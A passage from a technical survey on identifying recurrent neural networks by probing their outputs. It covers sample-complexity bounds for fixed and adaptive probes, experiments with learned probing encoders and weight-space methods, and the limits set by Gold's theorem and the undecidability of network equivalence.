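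The guarantee of 1% error is meaningless here, because an experimenter can always meet it by naming any of the 216 languages without probing. Each candidate function gives an empty reply unless its input is the beginning of a valid string. To begin a valid string in any of the languages, a ten-letter string must start with a and have its letters in alphabetical order, and only 220 of the 1,048,576 possible strings do. Any two of the languages therefore agree on at least 99.97% of random ten-letter strings.

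A recurrent network gives an output after every letter, which helps a little. About one random string in 64 begins with abb, and the output at that point shows whether the first offset is 1. But the last offset remains hidden. An input can distinguish the offsets 6, 6, 5 from 6, 6, 6 only if it begins with one a, seven b's, seven c's and six d's, which happens in about one random string in 4.4 trillion.

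Drawing the probes from valid strings solves this problem, since the outputs then reveal the offsets quickly, but the experimenter learns nothing about how the network responds to abba.

### Using the network on other inputs

The probing distribution can differ somewhat from the distribution of inputs in use. Suppose no input is more than C times as likely in use as it was during probing. If the inputs on which the candidate and the target differ have total probability at most ε under the probing distribution, they have total probability at most Cε in use. For a finite list of candidates, bringing this bound back down to ε takes C times as many probes.

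For sequences, C can grow quickly with length. If every symbol is up to 10% more likely in use than in probing, given the symbols before it, a sequence of 42 symbols can be up to 1.1^42, or about 55, times as likely. The number of probes needed then rises from 838 to about 46,000. If the network is probed with uniformly random ten-letter strings but receives only abbbccdddd in use, C is about a million and the bound on the error is far above 100%.

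No finite C exists if some input occurs in use but never in probing. If such new inputs make up a fraction ν of use, and the rest are at most C times as likely as in probing, the error can be as large as ν + Cε. The new inputs are typically sequences longer than any probe, and a guarantee for them needs another assumption, such as a limit on the number of states or fading memory.

### Differences that a model rarely reaches by itself

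A language model that generates text partly determines its own inputs, since each token it produces becomes the next input. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) studies what an experimenter can learn from complete responses when every query starts a new response from the beginning. Rege calls this "no-reset" access. The model returns to its initial state before each query, but the experimenter can't return it to a chosen *prefix*, a partial response from which it would continue.

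Suppose two models give the same next-token probabilities except after certain prefixes, and a response passes through one of those prefixes with probability r. After q queries, each of which may depend on the earlier replies, the total variation distance between the two models' records (the largest difference in the probability of any event) is at most qr. If both models were equally likely beforehand, the best guess about which one produced the record is right with probability at most 1/2 + qr/2.

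As long as no response reaches one of the special prefixes, the two models behave identically, so the replies contain no evidence of which model produced them. The chance that any of q responses reaches a special prefix is at most qr. Adapting the queries doesn't help, because the experimenter can't steer the response. The bound still holds if the experimenter sees the probability of every possible token at each step of the generated text.

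For example, a model may have four tokens and a hidden path of 21 tokens. Along the path, the right next token has probability 1/2 and each of the others has probability 1/6. After a wrong token, all four are equally likely from then on. Suppose the paths of two such models differ only in the last token. The probability that a response matches the first 20 tokens, and so reaches the point where the models differ, is 2⁻²⁰, again about one in a million. After 1,000 queries, the best guess about which model is being queried is right at most 50.05% of the time. To be right two thirds of the time, whichever model it is, the experimenter needs about 350,000 queries.

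The experimenter needs far fewer queries if they can choose the prefix. They sample the first token repeatedly, add the most frequent one to the prefix, and sample again. By Rege's bound, 129 samples at each of the 21 steps, or 2,709 in total, recover the whole path with 95% probability. If each reply gives the most likely next token, 21 queries are enough. As paths get longer, the number of queries grows only slightly faster than the length if the experimenter can choose the prefix, but exponentially if they can't.

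The type of reply matters once the experimenter can choose prefixes. Rege constructs models in which the most likely token is the same after every prefix, and the differences lie in the less likely ones. The experimenter learns nothing about these models from replies that give only the top token, but can identify them efficiently from samples or probabilities at chosen prefixes.

Someone who runs a recurrent network directly can always choose the prefix, as the adaptive interrogator did to follow the strings of a formal language. But this works only if the outputs along the way help locate the prefixes where the candidates differ. The hidden path gives a slight hint at every step, while a combination lock gives none.

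### Networks that agree in training and differ elsewhere

All this would matter less if networks with the same training also behaved alike on other inputs. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this on 3,400 recurrent networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. For each condition, they trained 50 networks from different random weights on one of four tasks. In the flip-flop task, the network remembers the last nonzero input on each of several channels. In delayed discrimination, it compares two pulses separated by a delay of 5 to 20 steps. The other two tasks are generating a sine wave of a given frequency and tracking a position from speed and direction. The standard networks had 128 hidden tanh neurons.

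Training stopped soon after the mean squared error fell below a threshold, which was 0.001 for the flip-flop, 0.01 for delayed discrimination and 0.05 for the other two tasks. The 50 networks in each condition therefore performed about equally well on the training task. The standard deviation of their final training errors was between 1.1% and 17.8% of the mean, and the average error was below 2% of its value before training.

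Huang and colleagues then doubled the delay in delayed discrimination and the length of the whole trial in the other tasks. They measured how much behaviour varied by the standard deviation of the 50 errors on these longer trials. Harder tasks, wider networks and penalties that favour simpler recurrent matrices all reduced this variation. The variation increased under training settings that made the networks change their internal features more, even though these networks had more similar internal dynamics on the training task. Their errors were also larger on average in three of the four tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that these networks had overfitted the training distribution.

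This measure probably misses some differences, because two networks can have the same error and still give different outputs. Even so, it shows the risk of probing only with training inputs. One of the 50 networks can look like an adequate substitute for another on those inputs but may stop matching it when the trials get longer.

Other work finds the same variety. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains networks one after another and penalises each new one if a linear formula can predict its activity from that of the earlier ones. The resulting networks solve the same tasks with different internal dynamics, and some do better than the usual solutions under difficult conditions outside the training distribution. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different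 solutions among networks with identical training settings, without using a penalty.

### When random inputs are enough

Random inputs can work well for automata even though the worst case is hopeless. *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) gives efficient algorithms for a learner who can't experiment and only watches an automaton's outputs on one random input sequence. An adversary may choose the transitions between states, but a coin flip decides each state's output. The algorithms learn to predict the outputs of typical automata of this kind.

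Choosing each state's output by a coin flip makes states easy to tell apart. Suppose two copies of the automaton start in different states and receive the same input. As long as both keep reaching new states that differ from each other, each step compares two new coin flips, so the outputs agree for j steps with probability 2^(−j). A few steps are therefore enough to distinguish most pairs. In a combination lock, all states but one give the same output, and coin flips almost never produce that pattern.

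The adversary can still give the automaton the transitions of a lock, so that only one input in 4^42 reaches a particular state. The learner will almost certainly never see that state, but it can succeed on a random walk anyway because it will rarely have to predict that state's output.

*Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (Ron and Rubinfeld, 1997) gives a learner that does recover the whole automaton. The learner chooses each input symbol but has no reset and no equivalence queries. Its running time is polynomial in the *cover time*, the smallest t for which a random walk of t steps from any state visits every state with probability at least 1/2. The network that counts a's in threes has a cover time of 3, because the walk must include at least two a's, and three random symbols from a and b include that many half the time. For a combination lock, the cover time is exponential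 in the number of states. The paper also gives an algorithm that works when random noise corrupts some outputs.

Another way to define a typical automaton is to choose its transitions at random. Fish and Reyzin (2017), in *Open Problem*, noted that no known algorithm learned such automata from uniformly random inputs faster than brute force. Cheng (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word*, solved this for automata with two input symbols. The learner receives random words of length m, each with one label, accepted or rejected. For almost all transition tables and any choice of accepting states, it runs in polynomial time and predicts the labels of new random words of length m with error at most ε.

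Cheng's main difficulty was that recognising a hidden state requires the responses to two continuations from that state, but each word gives the response to only one. The algorithm estimates how the two responses are related by comparing averages over histories of length l and l + 1. Pairs of runs that are still in different states contribute almost equally at both lengths, so a weighted subtraction cancels their contribution and leaves that of pairs in the same state.

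The result is still far from practical, since even a simpler version of the algorithm needs on the order of n^573,722 words when the words are as long as the number of states n. The guarantee for Cheng's learner also applies only to new words of the same length as the training words. Cheng also disproved a conjecture by Fish and Reyzin about how soon a random automaton forgets its starting state. If two copies start in different states and read the same random word of cn letters, the fraction of words that leave them in different states approaches e^(−c) for large n. With 123 states, that suggests about 37% after 123 letters, and lowering the fraction to 1/123 would take about 590 letters. The results of much shorter probes will often still depend on where the automaton started.

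## Learned probes and what they recover from trained LSTMs

An experimenter can also start with arbitrary probes and adjust them by gradient descent until the network's outputs are useful for some purpose, such as predicting which task it has learned. Herrmann and colleagues did this for LSTMs in 2024. Their *probing encoder* is a neural network that feeds probes to an LSTM and turns the outputs into a vector of 16 numbers. No theorem establishes how much of the LSTM's behaviour this vector determines, so the evidence comes from experiments.

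### How the encoder works

For the LSTMs that model formal languages, each step of the encoder goes as follows:

1. An input network takes a stored vector that belongs to this step and turns it into eight probe inputs of six numbers each.
2. Eight copies of the LSTM under study receive one input each. The copies have the same weights but separate hidden states, so they run eight sequences in parallel.
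3. An output network compresses the 8 × 6 = 48 output numbers into one vector.
4. A summariser, itself a two-layer LSTM, reads this vector and updates its memory.

The summariser produces the 16-number vector after 22 steps, when it has processed 1,056 output numbers. Training adjusts the stored vectors and the weights of the input network, the output network and the summariser, but leaves the LSTM under study unchanged.

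This version of the encoder is fixed, because every LSTM receives the same eight sequences. To make it adaptive, Herrmann and colleagues feed the summariser's latest output back to the input network in place of a stored vector, so each new probe can depend on all earlier outputs from all eight copies.

The input network can produce any six real numbers as a probe, including mixtures of tokens that no text would contain. Gradient descent improves a probe by calculating how a small change in it would affect the LSTM's outputs, so training requires access to the LSTM's weights or at least its gradients. After training, the encoder needs only the LSTM's outputs. The encoder has about 1.24 million weights, compared with 13,766 in each LSTM it examines.

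### Training the encoder with an emulator

Herrmann and colleagues train the encoder together with an *emulator*, another LSTM that learns to imitate many different networks. The emulator receives the 16-number vector at the start of a sequence, then the same inputs as the original network, and has to reproduce the original's output at each step. The vector is its only source of information about which network to imitate, so the loss falls if the encoder puts useful information there.

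The loss for each output is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the emulator's probability for a token and q is the original network's. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the original gives them probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. An emulator that gives each 0.5 has a loss of 2.76. If the original instead gives each 0.5 and the emulator gives 0.999 and 0.001, the loss is only 0.69. The loss therefore penalises an emulator heavily for predicting tokens that the original would almost never produce, but fairly lightly for leaving out some that it would. After a few a's, for instance, both another a and a b may be legal, and an emulator that nearly always predicts b has only a moderate loss.

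The training data consist of 100 recorded runs, or *rollouts*, of each network. For the language models, each rollout is a string that the network generated by sampling a token from its output and feeding it back in. The objective rewards the encoder only for detecting differences that appear in these rollouts. If two LSTMs generate the same strings but respond differently to abba, the objective does not reward the encoder for detecting that difference. The rollouts also omit most rare behaviour. A prefix that a network generates once in 1,000 strings has less than a 10% chance of appearing in its 100 rollouts.

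The size of the vector also limits how much it can record about an LSTM. Its sixteen 32-bit numbers hold 512 bits, far more than the 8 bits needed to name one of 216 languages but far less than the 440,512 bits of an LSTM's weights. The vector can record which language an LSTM has learned and how well, but it can't distinguish more than 2^512 behaviours, however informative the probes are.

### Two collections of LSTMs

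Herrmann and colleagues trained 1,000 LSTMs on formal languages and 1,000 on handwritten digits. They ran each for 20,000 training steps and saved its weights nine times, at steps 0, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000. Each collection therefore contains 9,000 networks. A ninth of them were saved at step 0, when the weights were still random, and have learned nothing about their task.

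The languages have the form aⁿ b^(n+i) c^(n+j) d^(n+k), with i, j and k each between −3 and 2. The digit networks read each image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, as a sequence of 49 small tiles and predict the digit after every tile. All the digits for a given network are rotated by the same angle, and this angle differs between networks.

The networks used for validation had different tasks from those used for training, so the encoder had to handle languages and angles it hadn't encountered before, which is harder than picking a function from a known list. A further test set contained held-out tasks that were slightly different in kind: the languages with the smallest offsets, such as aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ, and digit rotations between 312 and 360 degrees.

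The comparison included four encoders that read the weights:

- *Layer-wise statistics* summarises each group of weights by its mean, standard deviation and five quantiles.
- *Flattened weights* feeds all the weights into an ordinary feedforward network as one long list.
- The *parameter transformer* treats each neuron's weights as one item in a sequence.
- *DWSNet* has the symmetry built in, so it gives the same vector however the neurons are ordered.

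All the encoders have between 1.2 and 1.3 million weights, except the flattened-weights encoder, which has 1.8 million on the language networks and almost 2 million on the digit networks. Herrmann and colleagues trained each encoder 15 times from different random seeds.

### How well the emulators imitated

These are the average losses on the validation networks, with 95% confidence intervals for the two probing encoders:

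| Encoder | Formal languages | Digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer-wise statistics | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Flattened weights | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| Parameter transformer | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| DWSNet | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Fixed probing | 0.023 (0.019–0.029) | 0.017 (0.016–0.017) |
| Adaptive probing | 0.015 (0.008–0.022) | 0.017 (0.017–0.018) |

Both kinds of probing did clearly better than reading the weights. On the languages, even fixed probing had about half the loss of the best weight-reading encoder. Part of the explanation is that a huge number of weight settings are equivalent, since reordering the neurons consistently doesn't change what the network does. Herrmann and colleagues reordered the neurons at random while training the flattened-weights encoder and the parameter transformer, but neither learned to ignore the order. Layer-wise statistics ignores it automatically, but also ignores reorderings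 that do change what the network does. DWSNet handles this symmetry correctly and still did no better than the other weight-reading encoders on the languages, so symmetry can't be the whole explanation.

The advantage of adaptive over fixed probing is less certain. On the languages, the two methods' intervals overlap and their means differ by roughly 1.8 standard errors. Stronger evidence comes from the strings the emulators generate. Herrmann and colleagues chose language LSTMs at 16 levels of performance, from the worst to the best, and measured how often each one's emulator generated a valid string. The emulators performed about as well as the original LSTMs only with the adaptive encoder.

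The vectors from the adaptive encoder are also easy to interpret. When the vectors are plotted in two dimensions, the LSTMs form one cluster per language, and within each cluster they are arranged by how accurately they generate that language. For the digit networks, position in the plot reflects rotation angle and accuracy.

An emulator's accuracy can be misleading. With the parameter transformer, the digit emulators classified digits well even when the LSTMs they were meant to imitate did so badly. The transformer's vectors contained almost no useful information, and Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the emulator had simply learned to recognise digits at any rotation. Its predictions could be vague, which gave it the worst loss in the table, but accuracy depends only on whether the right digit has the highest probability. An emulator that receives the same vector for every network would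 be a useful baseline, because it would show how much of the imitation is possible without information about the individual network.

### Predicting other properties

Herrmann and colleagues also froze the trained encoders and used their vectors to predict properties of each network. For comparison, they trained the same encoders from scratch to predict these properties, without an emulator.

The pre-trained adaptive encoder identified the language in the further test set far better than any other method. Both pre-trained probing encoders identified the rotation angle best. Without pre-training, the fixed encoder did best on the angle, and the adaptive one was noticeably worse. Herrmann and colleagues suspect that a label gives an adaptive encoder too little feedback to learn good probes. The name of a language provides less than 8 bits per network, while 100 rollouts of 42 steps provide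 4,200 outputs to imitate.

Probing had no general advantage for other properties. The DWSNet encoder gave the most consistent results for the digit networks' accuracy, their training step and the gap between their performance on training and new data. Reading the weights probably helps with the training step because the weights may continue to grow or shrink after the behaviour has settled.

Across all encoders and seeds, the emulation loss correlated strongly with the loss in predicting the language (0.985), but much less with the loss in predicting how accurately an LSTM generated its language (0.509). A mediocre imitation may be enough to judge a network's accuracy.

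### How many probes the encoder used

Adaptive probing was hard to train. Some of the 15 runs reached a very low loss and others failed, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. In an adaptive encoder, the effect of an early probe passes repeatedly through the LSTM, the summariser and the next probe, and gradients often become unstable in such long loops.

The best run had a very low loss with only one probing sequence. Extra sequences mainly made success more likely. According to the theory, an adaptive experimenter also needs only one sequence.

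The length of the sequences mattered more. Seven steps were too few for the adaptive encoder to learn anything useful, and 22 were enough to identify every language. The lengths of the languages' strings explain these numbers. After the start marker, seven steps leave room for six letters, and only 111 of the 216 languages have a string that short. Twelve steps leave room for a complete string in 207 of them. An experimenter who always starts with three a's, which every language allows, needs at most five b's, five c's and five d's to finish the string, for a maximum of 19 steps including the start marker. Sequences longer than 22 steps didn't improve the results and sometimes made training less stable.

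Herrmann and colleagues examined how encoders with a single probing sequence probed an LSTM with offsets −3, −1 and 1. With 12, 22 or 42 steps, the encoder fed the LSTM a string from the LSTM's own language. The encoder learned this strategy without being programmed to use it, and an adaptive interrogator uses the same strategy in the proof of the exponential gap.

### Do the experiments confirm the theory?

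Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the results on formal languages confirm their theoretical prediction. Han and colleagues go further, crediting adaptive probing of recurrent networks with exponential gains in efficiency. The experiments support a weaker conclusion, because real LSTMs differ from the functions in the proof in ways that help a fixed experimenter.

In the proof, a fixed probe with the wrong number of b's gets an empty reply, which provides no information about the later offsets. An LSTM never gives an empty reply, because it assigns every token some probability after every input, and it uses the same weights for illegal strings as for legal ones. If it stores the number of b's as a quantity in its memory, for example, its outputs after one b too many may still depend on the offsets. An encoder can learn to read these outputs even though the LSTM's training never specified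 them.

The encoders can also use real-valued probes. If readings were exact, a single random sequence of these would be enough to identify an LSTM's behaviour, so in principle fixed probing doesn't need exponentially many sequences.

The numbers of probes aren't directly comparable either. In the theory, a probe is one string with one reply, and identifying one of 216 languages takes 198 fixed probes. Eight sequences of 22 steps give 176 replies, each made up of six numbers instead of a list of legal tokens. If the LSTMs behaved like the idealised functions and the probes were strings of tokens, fixed probing would need 36 sequences, one for each combination of b's and c's. Eight sequences could cover at most eight of these combinations, so they could determine the last offset for at most 48 of the 216 languages.

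Both encoders had the same eight sequences, so the experiment compares what they achieved with equal numbers of probes, not how many probes each needs. A direct test would train LSTMs on languages with three, four, five and six letters and find the smallest number of fixed sequences that identifies them. In the theory, each extra letter multiplies that number by six. Herrmann and colleagues used only four letters, so their results can't show whether the number grows exponentially.

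Fixed probing may also have performed worse for a reason unrelated to the number of probes. With the fixed encoder, the emulators imitated the training LSTMs better than the validation ones, even though Herrmann and colleagues stopped training when the validation loss was lowest. The fixed probes thus produced enough information to distinguish many of the training networks, but the encoder was less able to extract it from the outputs of LSTMs trained on new languages. The theory of probe counts doesn't cover this problem, because it assumes an interrogator that already knows every candidate.

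The digit networks provide no evidence for or against the exponential gap. Adaptive and fixed probing had the same loss, as one would expect if early answers don't help in choosing later probes.

### Better probes for feedforward networks

Most work on learned probes since then has dealt with feedforward networks. In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) first checked whether learning the probes is worthwhile. They used small networks that each store one picture by mapping the coordinates of a point to its brightness. The task was to identify what the picture shows from the network's outputs at a limited number of points.

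A classifier identified the type of clothing in Fashion-MNIST pictures with 80.8% accuracy using 128 learned probe points and 85.6% using 128 random ones. The learned probes apparently did worse because they overfitted the training networks. None of Herrmann and colleagues' six encoders used random probes, so their experiments don't show how much of the success with LSTMs came from learning the probes and how much from learning to interpret the outputs.

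Kahana and colleagues' solution, ProbeGen, produces all the probes with one shared generator. Each probe has its own stored code, which the generator turns into an input through several linear layers with no nonlinearities between them. The stacked layers can produce only what a single linear layer could, but stacking changes which solutions gradient descent tends to find and makes overfitting less likely. For images, the layers are convolutional, which gives the probes some local structure. ProbeGen reached 87.7% on the clothing task with 128 probes and 84.4% with 32.

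Herrmann and colleagues' fixed encoder already has a shared generator, because the same input network turns the stored vectors for all steps into probes. But that network is nonlinear, and Kahana and colleagues found that adding nonlinearities to their own generator increased overfitting. A linear input network might therefore help fixed probing with new languages. Kahana and colleagues left adaptive probing for future work, citing Herrmann and colleagues' results as a sign that it could be effective.

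Sarangi and colleagues followed in 2026 with HiddenProbe, which records every hidden layer as well as the output. A separate module for each layer combines the neurons' responses regardless of the neurons' order, and a final network makes the prediction. The table compares ordinary learned probes with both newer methods. The scores for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, are values of Kendall's τ. They measure how well a method ranks image classifiers by test accuracy, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

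| Task | Ordinary learned probes | ProbeGen | HiddenProbe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit in a stored picture | 95.5% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Clothing in a stored picture | 80.8% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Ranking CIFAR-10 classifiers | 0.936 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| Ranking CIFAR-10 classifiers of varied design | 0.889 | 0.932 | 0.940 |

If no two classifiers are tied, a τ of 0.957 means the method puts about 98% of pairs in the right order. Part of this ranking is easy, since poor classifiers tend to give more uniform probabilities. Kahana and colleagues achieved a τ of 0.877 on the varied designs using only entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities in each answer are.

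HiddenProbe's gains over ProbeGen are small in the table but larger in other cases. For classifiers of street-view house numbers, HiddenProbe raised τ from ProbeGen's 0.873 to 0.957, while a method that reads the weights scored 0.931. On small transformers trained to classify digits, HiddenProbe scored 0.920, ProbeGen 0.898 and the best weight-reading method 0.911. For transformers that classify news articles, the scores were 0.916, 0.885 and 0.914. ProbeGen, which uses only outputs, scored below the weight-reading method in all three cases, so outputs alone don't always give better predictions than the weights, even with well-designed probes.

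Sarangi and colleagues also varied the number of probes from 16 to 256. HiddenProbe generally needed at most half as many probes as ProbeGen to reach the same performance. This agrees qualitatively with their theory, in which recording hidden layers lowers the number of probes that guarantees identification. But all these methods use far fewer than 2q + 1 probes, which is possible because they only have to predict a single property of similarly trained networks.

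### Probing one weight matrix

Running a large network in full on every probe can take too much computation. In *What Linear Probes Miss*, Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026) improve a method that needs less, which multiplies a single layer's weight matrix by learned probe vectors. This is also called probing, but it requires the weights, and the results describe the layer instead of the network's behaviour.

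If a layer has more inputs than there are probes, different weight matrices can produce the same outputs. For example, if a layer with two inputs and one output is probed with (1, 0), the weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) both produce 1. Multiplying this output by the transposed weights distinguishes the two, because it gives (1, 0) for the first and (1, 1) for the second. Heo and colleagues' method, MVProbe, therefore combines the outputs from probing four matrices: the weight matrix X, its transpose, and the product of the two in either order.

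Heo and colleagues tested MVProbe on image networks from Model Jungle, a public collection of trained models. Each network had learned 50 of the 100 classes in a standard dataset, and the task was to identify which ones, so guessing would be right half the time. For ResNets, a common type of image network, MVProbe was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the earlier single-layer method, ProbeX, and 87.2% for ProbeX with four times the usual number of probes. The new kinds of outputs explain only a small part of this gain, because the same design reached 90.4% just by multiplying X by ordinary probes.

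The extra answers may matter more when there are many possible classes. For small add-ons to an image generator, each trained on one of 1,000 classes, MVProbe identified the class 97.9% of the time and ProbeX 35.8%.

### Using the hidden states of recurrent networks

*Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding* (Cotler, Tai and colleagues, 2023) compares networks' hidden states as well as their outputs, because outputs alone can't reveal which algorithm a network uses. Its method, DYNAMO, trains one network to imitate many others, as does the probing encoder for LSTMs, which came out a year later.

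The imitator, which they call a meta-model, is a GRU that receives an extra vector at every step, usually of 16 numbers. This vector determines which network it imitates. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a network from the collection and run it on a text.
2. Run the meta-model on the same text with that network's vector.
3. Compare the outputs of the two.
4. Convert the meta-model's hidden states with a map that belongs to that network, and compare the result with the network's own hidden states.
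5. Adjust the meta-model, the map and the vector to reduce both differences.

Because each network has its own map, the order of its neurons doesn't matter, and networks with different numbers of neurons can share a meta-model. But DYNAMO has no encoder, so it has to fit a vector to each new network, whereas a trained probing encoder only has to run its probes. DYNAMO also uses ordinary text instead of learned probes, and therefore shares the limitation of imitating only the behaviour that the chosen inputs bring out.

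Cotler and colleagues applied the method to small collections of networks, mostly GRUs that judge whether a film review is positive. The vectors formed separate groups by how much training data the networks had received, whether they were GRUs or simple recurrent networks, and whether they had learned to judge reviews or sort news articles. Two to six directions accounted for 95% of the variation among the vectors.

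The meta-model also works with vectors that don't belong to any network in the collection. For a collection of 20 GRUs trained on a quarter or half of the reviews, Cotler and colleagues kept the meta-model fixed and adjusted only the vector, using a few additional labelled reviews. The meta-model with the adjusted vector was 86.4% accurate, compared with 80.3% for the best GRU in the collection and 81.6% for the same procedure with a meta-model based on a single GRU. The meta-model had combined information from several networks, so a point between two vectors doesn't necessarily describe a network that anyone has trained.

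In a test with image networks, comparing both hidden states and outputs separated networks trained on different amounts of data. When Cotler and colleagues compared only the hidden states, that separation disappeared, although networks trained on differently altered images still formed loose groups.

### Newer tests on recurrent networks

There is still little evidence on how well learned probing works on recurrent networks. ProbeGen, MVProbe and HiddenProbe were all tested on feedforward networks or transformers. In their 2026 survey, Han and colleagues note that collections of trained sequence models are less common than those of image models, because recurrent networks take more resources to train and are more sensitive to how training proceeds. The only recurrent networks in their table of representative collections are the LSTMs from 2024.

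*Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) introduced a larger collection, the Tiny RNN Zoo, which contains 10,000 recurrent networks that answer arithmetic questions one character at a time, with numbers of up to five digits. The paper predicted each network's accuracy from its weights. The collection would also be a good test for adaptive probing, because a network may fail only on certain sums, such as those with several carries in a row. An encoder that detects an early mistake could choose its next questions accordingly.

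## Where probing cannot succeed or cannot be computed

Some limits on probing would remain even with better encoders. For some classes of functions, no amount of input-output data lets a learner settle on the right one. For some classes of networks, no algorithm can decide whether two members behave the same, even given all their weights. For other classes, a few hundred answers determine the network, but computing the network from those answers would take too long.

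### Learning with unlimited time

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what a learner can achieve if it never has to stop. The learner receives input-output pairs of an unknown function one at a time, and every input eventually appears. After each pair, it names a program. It succeeds, by the criterion called *identification in the limit*, if every program it names from some point on is correct.

Requiring a learner to reach the right answer eventually, without having to know when it has, is much weaker than the guarantees for finite lists. For example, in the infinite list of functions that each return 0 on a secret positive input, no fixed number of probes is sure to find the secret input, but a learner that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually reach it.

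Gold proved that even this is impossible for the class of all computable functions that give an output on every input. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, describe the proof as a diagonal argument that makes any given learner change its mind infinitely often. With outputs 0 and 1, it can go like this:

1. Show the learner the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, each with output 0.
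2. The function that always returns 0 is computable, so a successful learner must at some point name a program that returns 0 on the next input.
3. Make the output on that input 1, so that the program is wrong.
4. Go back to showing 0s until the learner again names a program that returns 0 on the next input, and make that output 1 too.

Every round ends because the outputs so far, followed by endless 0s, also form a computable function. The learner is wrong about the finished function infinitely often. This function belongs to the class because a program can compute it by simulating the learner.

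Letting the learner choose the inputs doesn't help, because each new 1 can go on an input that the learner hasn't tried. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) point out in *Differentiable Exact Learning* that Gold proved this version as well.

### What restores learnability

Gold's argument requires that there be no bound on how long the unknown function takes to compute. Papazov and Flammarion prove that a known type of bound makes learning in the limit possible. For example, a single learner can identify every function computable in polynomial time.

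The learner works through a list of programs, each paired with a time limit, and names the first one that fits all the data. A program that doesn't answer within its limit counts as wrong, so the learner never waits forever. Every wrong candidate ahead of the right one eventually fails on some input. But the number of Turing machines with n states grows faster than exponentially in n, so this method is far too slow to use.

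Gold's theorem therefore doesn't apply to a recurrent network that gives an output after every symbol. With ReLU neurons and rational weights, each step takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications, and a learner can go through the list of all such networks in the same way. The theorem becomes relevant if a network can keep computing, with no limit on the number of steps, before it gives an output.

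Timing information also helps. Papazov and Flammarion prove that a learner can identify every computable function in the limit if each input-output pair comes with an upper bound on the number of steps the computation took, correct up to an unknown constant factor. An experimenter could get this bound by timing the black box with a stopwatch. The proof needs no further assumption for Turing machines, but for other physical devices it assumes that a Turing machine can simulate them with a limited slowdown.

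A third option is to let the learner watch a Turing machine work, seeing each symbol it reads or writes and each move it makes, but not its internal state. The unknown part is then a finite automaton that turns observed symbols into actions, and the learner can identify it by going through a list of automata.

Even so, nobody can calculate in general how much data this takes. A *characteristic set* is a set of inputs after which the learner is right and stays right, whatever else it sees. Papazov and Flammarion prove that the amount of data in such a set has no computable upper bound, even given the machine's full description, and even for machines that run in linear time. Ordinary finite automata have characteristic sets of polynomial size if the experimenter can choose any input, but here the machine's own moves determine what it reads next, so some transitions may be very hard to reach.

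### Learning a controller from its actions

Papazov and colleagues tried this kind of learning in practice, using gradient descent instead of a list. Their recurrent *controller* moves around an unlimited grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. They train it on the actions of an expert program. In the main design, each symbol multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix, as in a weighted automaton.

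The controllers learned binary addition from 25 action traces on numbers of up to three digits, and several then added 5,000-digit numbers. Adding two numbers made of 5,000 ones takes 50,070,010 steps, and these controllers got every step right. After learning from 100 traces of multiplication on numbers of up to five digits, they multiplied 1,000-digit numbers. Simple recurrent networks and GRUs handled numbers of the same lengths.

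Another controller, with 4,335 weights, learned to simulate Turing machines from 75 traces of five machines on inputs of at most five symbols. It then worked on inputs of 500 symbols, including for five machines that weren't in the training data.

No finite test can show that a controller is right on every input, so Papazov and colleagues also extracted finite automata from some of the trained controllers. One method runs a controller on random inputs, groups nearby hidden vectors into states and merges states until each symbol leads to exactly one next state. GPT-6 Astra then proved that eight extracted automata follow the expert's rules on inputs of any length. These proofs extend to the trained networks only if their hidden vectors on all other inputs fit the same automata, which the experiments support but don't prove. The extraction uses hidden states or weights, so it needs more access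 than probing.

### Why equivalence is undecidable

Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of recurrent networks of a certain type, whether the two are functionally equivalent. These networks have one layer of ReLU neurons, rational weights and a softmax output, which turns scores into next-token probabilities. Their hidden values are exact fractions with no limit on their length.

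The proof builds on a construction by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, in which a recurrent network simulates a Turing machine. A Turing machine's tape is equivalent to two stacks, and one neuron can hold a whole stack. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain that the stack's contents become the digits of a fraction in base 4. For example, the contents 1, 0, 1 become 1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64. To push a new digit, the network divides the fraction by 4 and adds the digit divided by 4. If the top digit is 1, the fraction is at least 1/4, and if it is 0, the fraction is below 1/12. This gap lets the network read the top digit exactly with the function

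ReLU(6x − 1/2) − ReLU(6x − 3/2),

which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Chen and colleagues take a recurrent network that simulates a Turing machine and give it an alphabet with a single symbol, a, and an end marker. At each step, the network assigns each of the two a probability of 1/2, unless the Turing machine has just halted. If it halts after T steps, the probability of the end marker at that step is e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. A second network always assigns each a probability of 1/2. The two networks are equivalent exactly when the Turing machine never halts, so an algorithm that decided equivalence would solve the halting problem.

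With only one symbol, there is just one probe of each length. If the machine halts, a long enough run of a's will reveal the difference, but no formula can give a length that is always sufficient, just as no formula can bound the search for an input that separates two arbitrary programs. Reading the weights doesn't help, because the theorem already covers algorithms that are given them.

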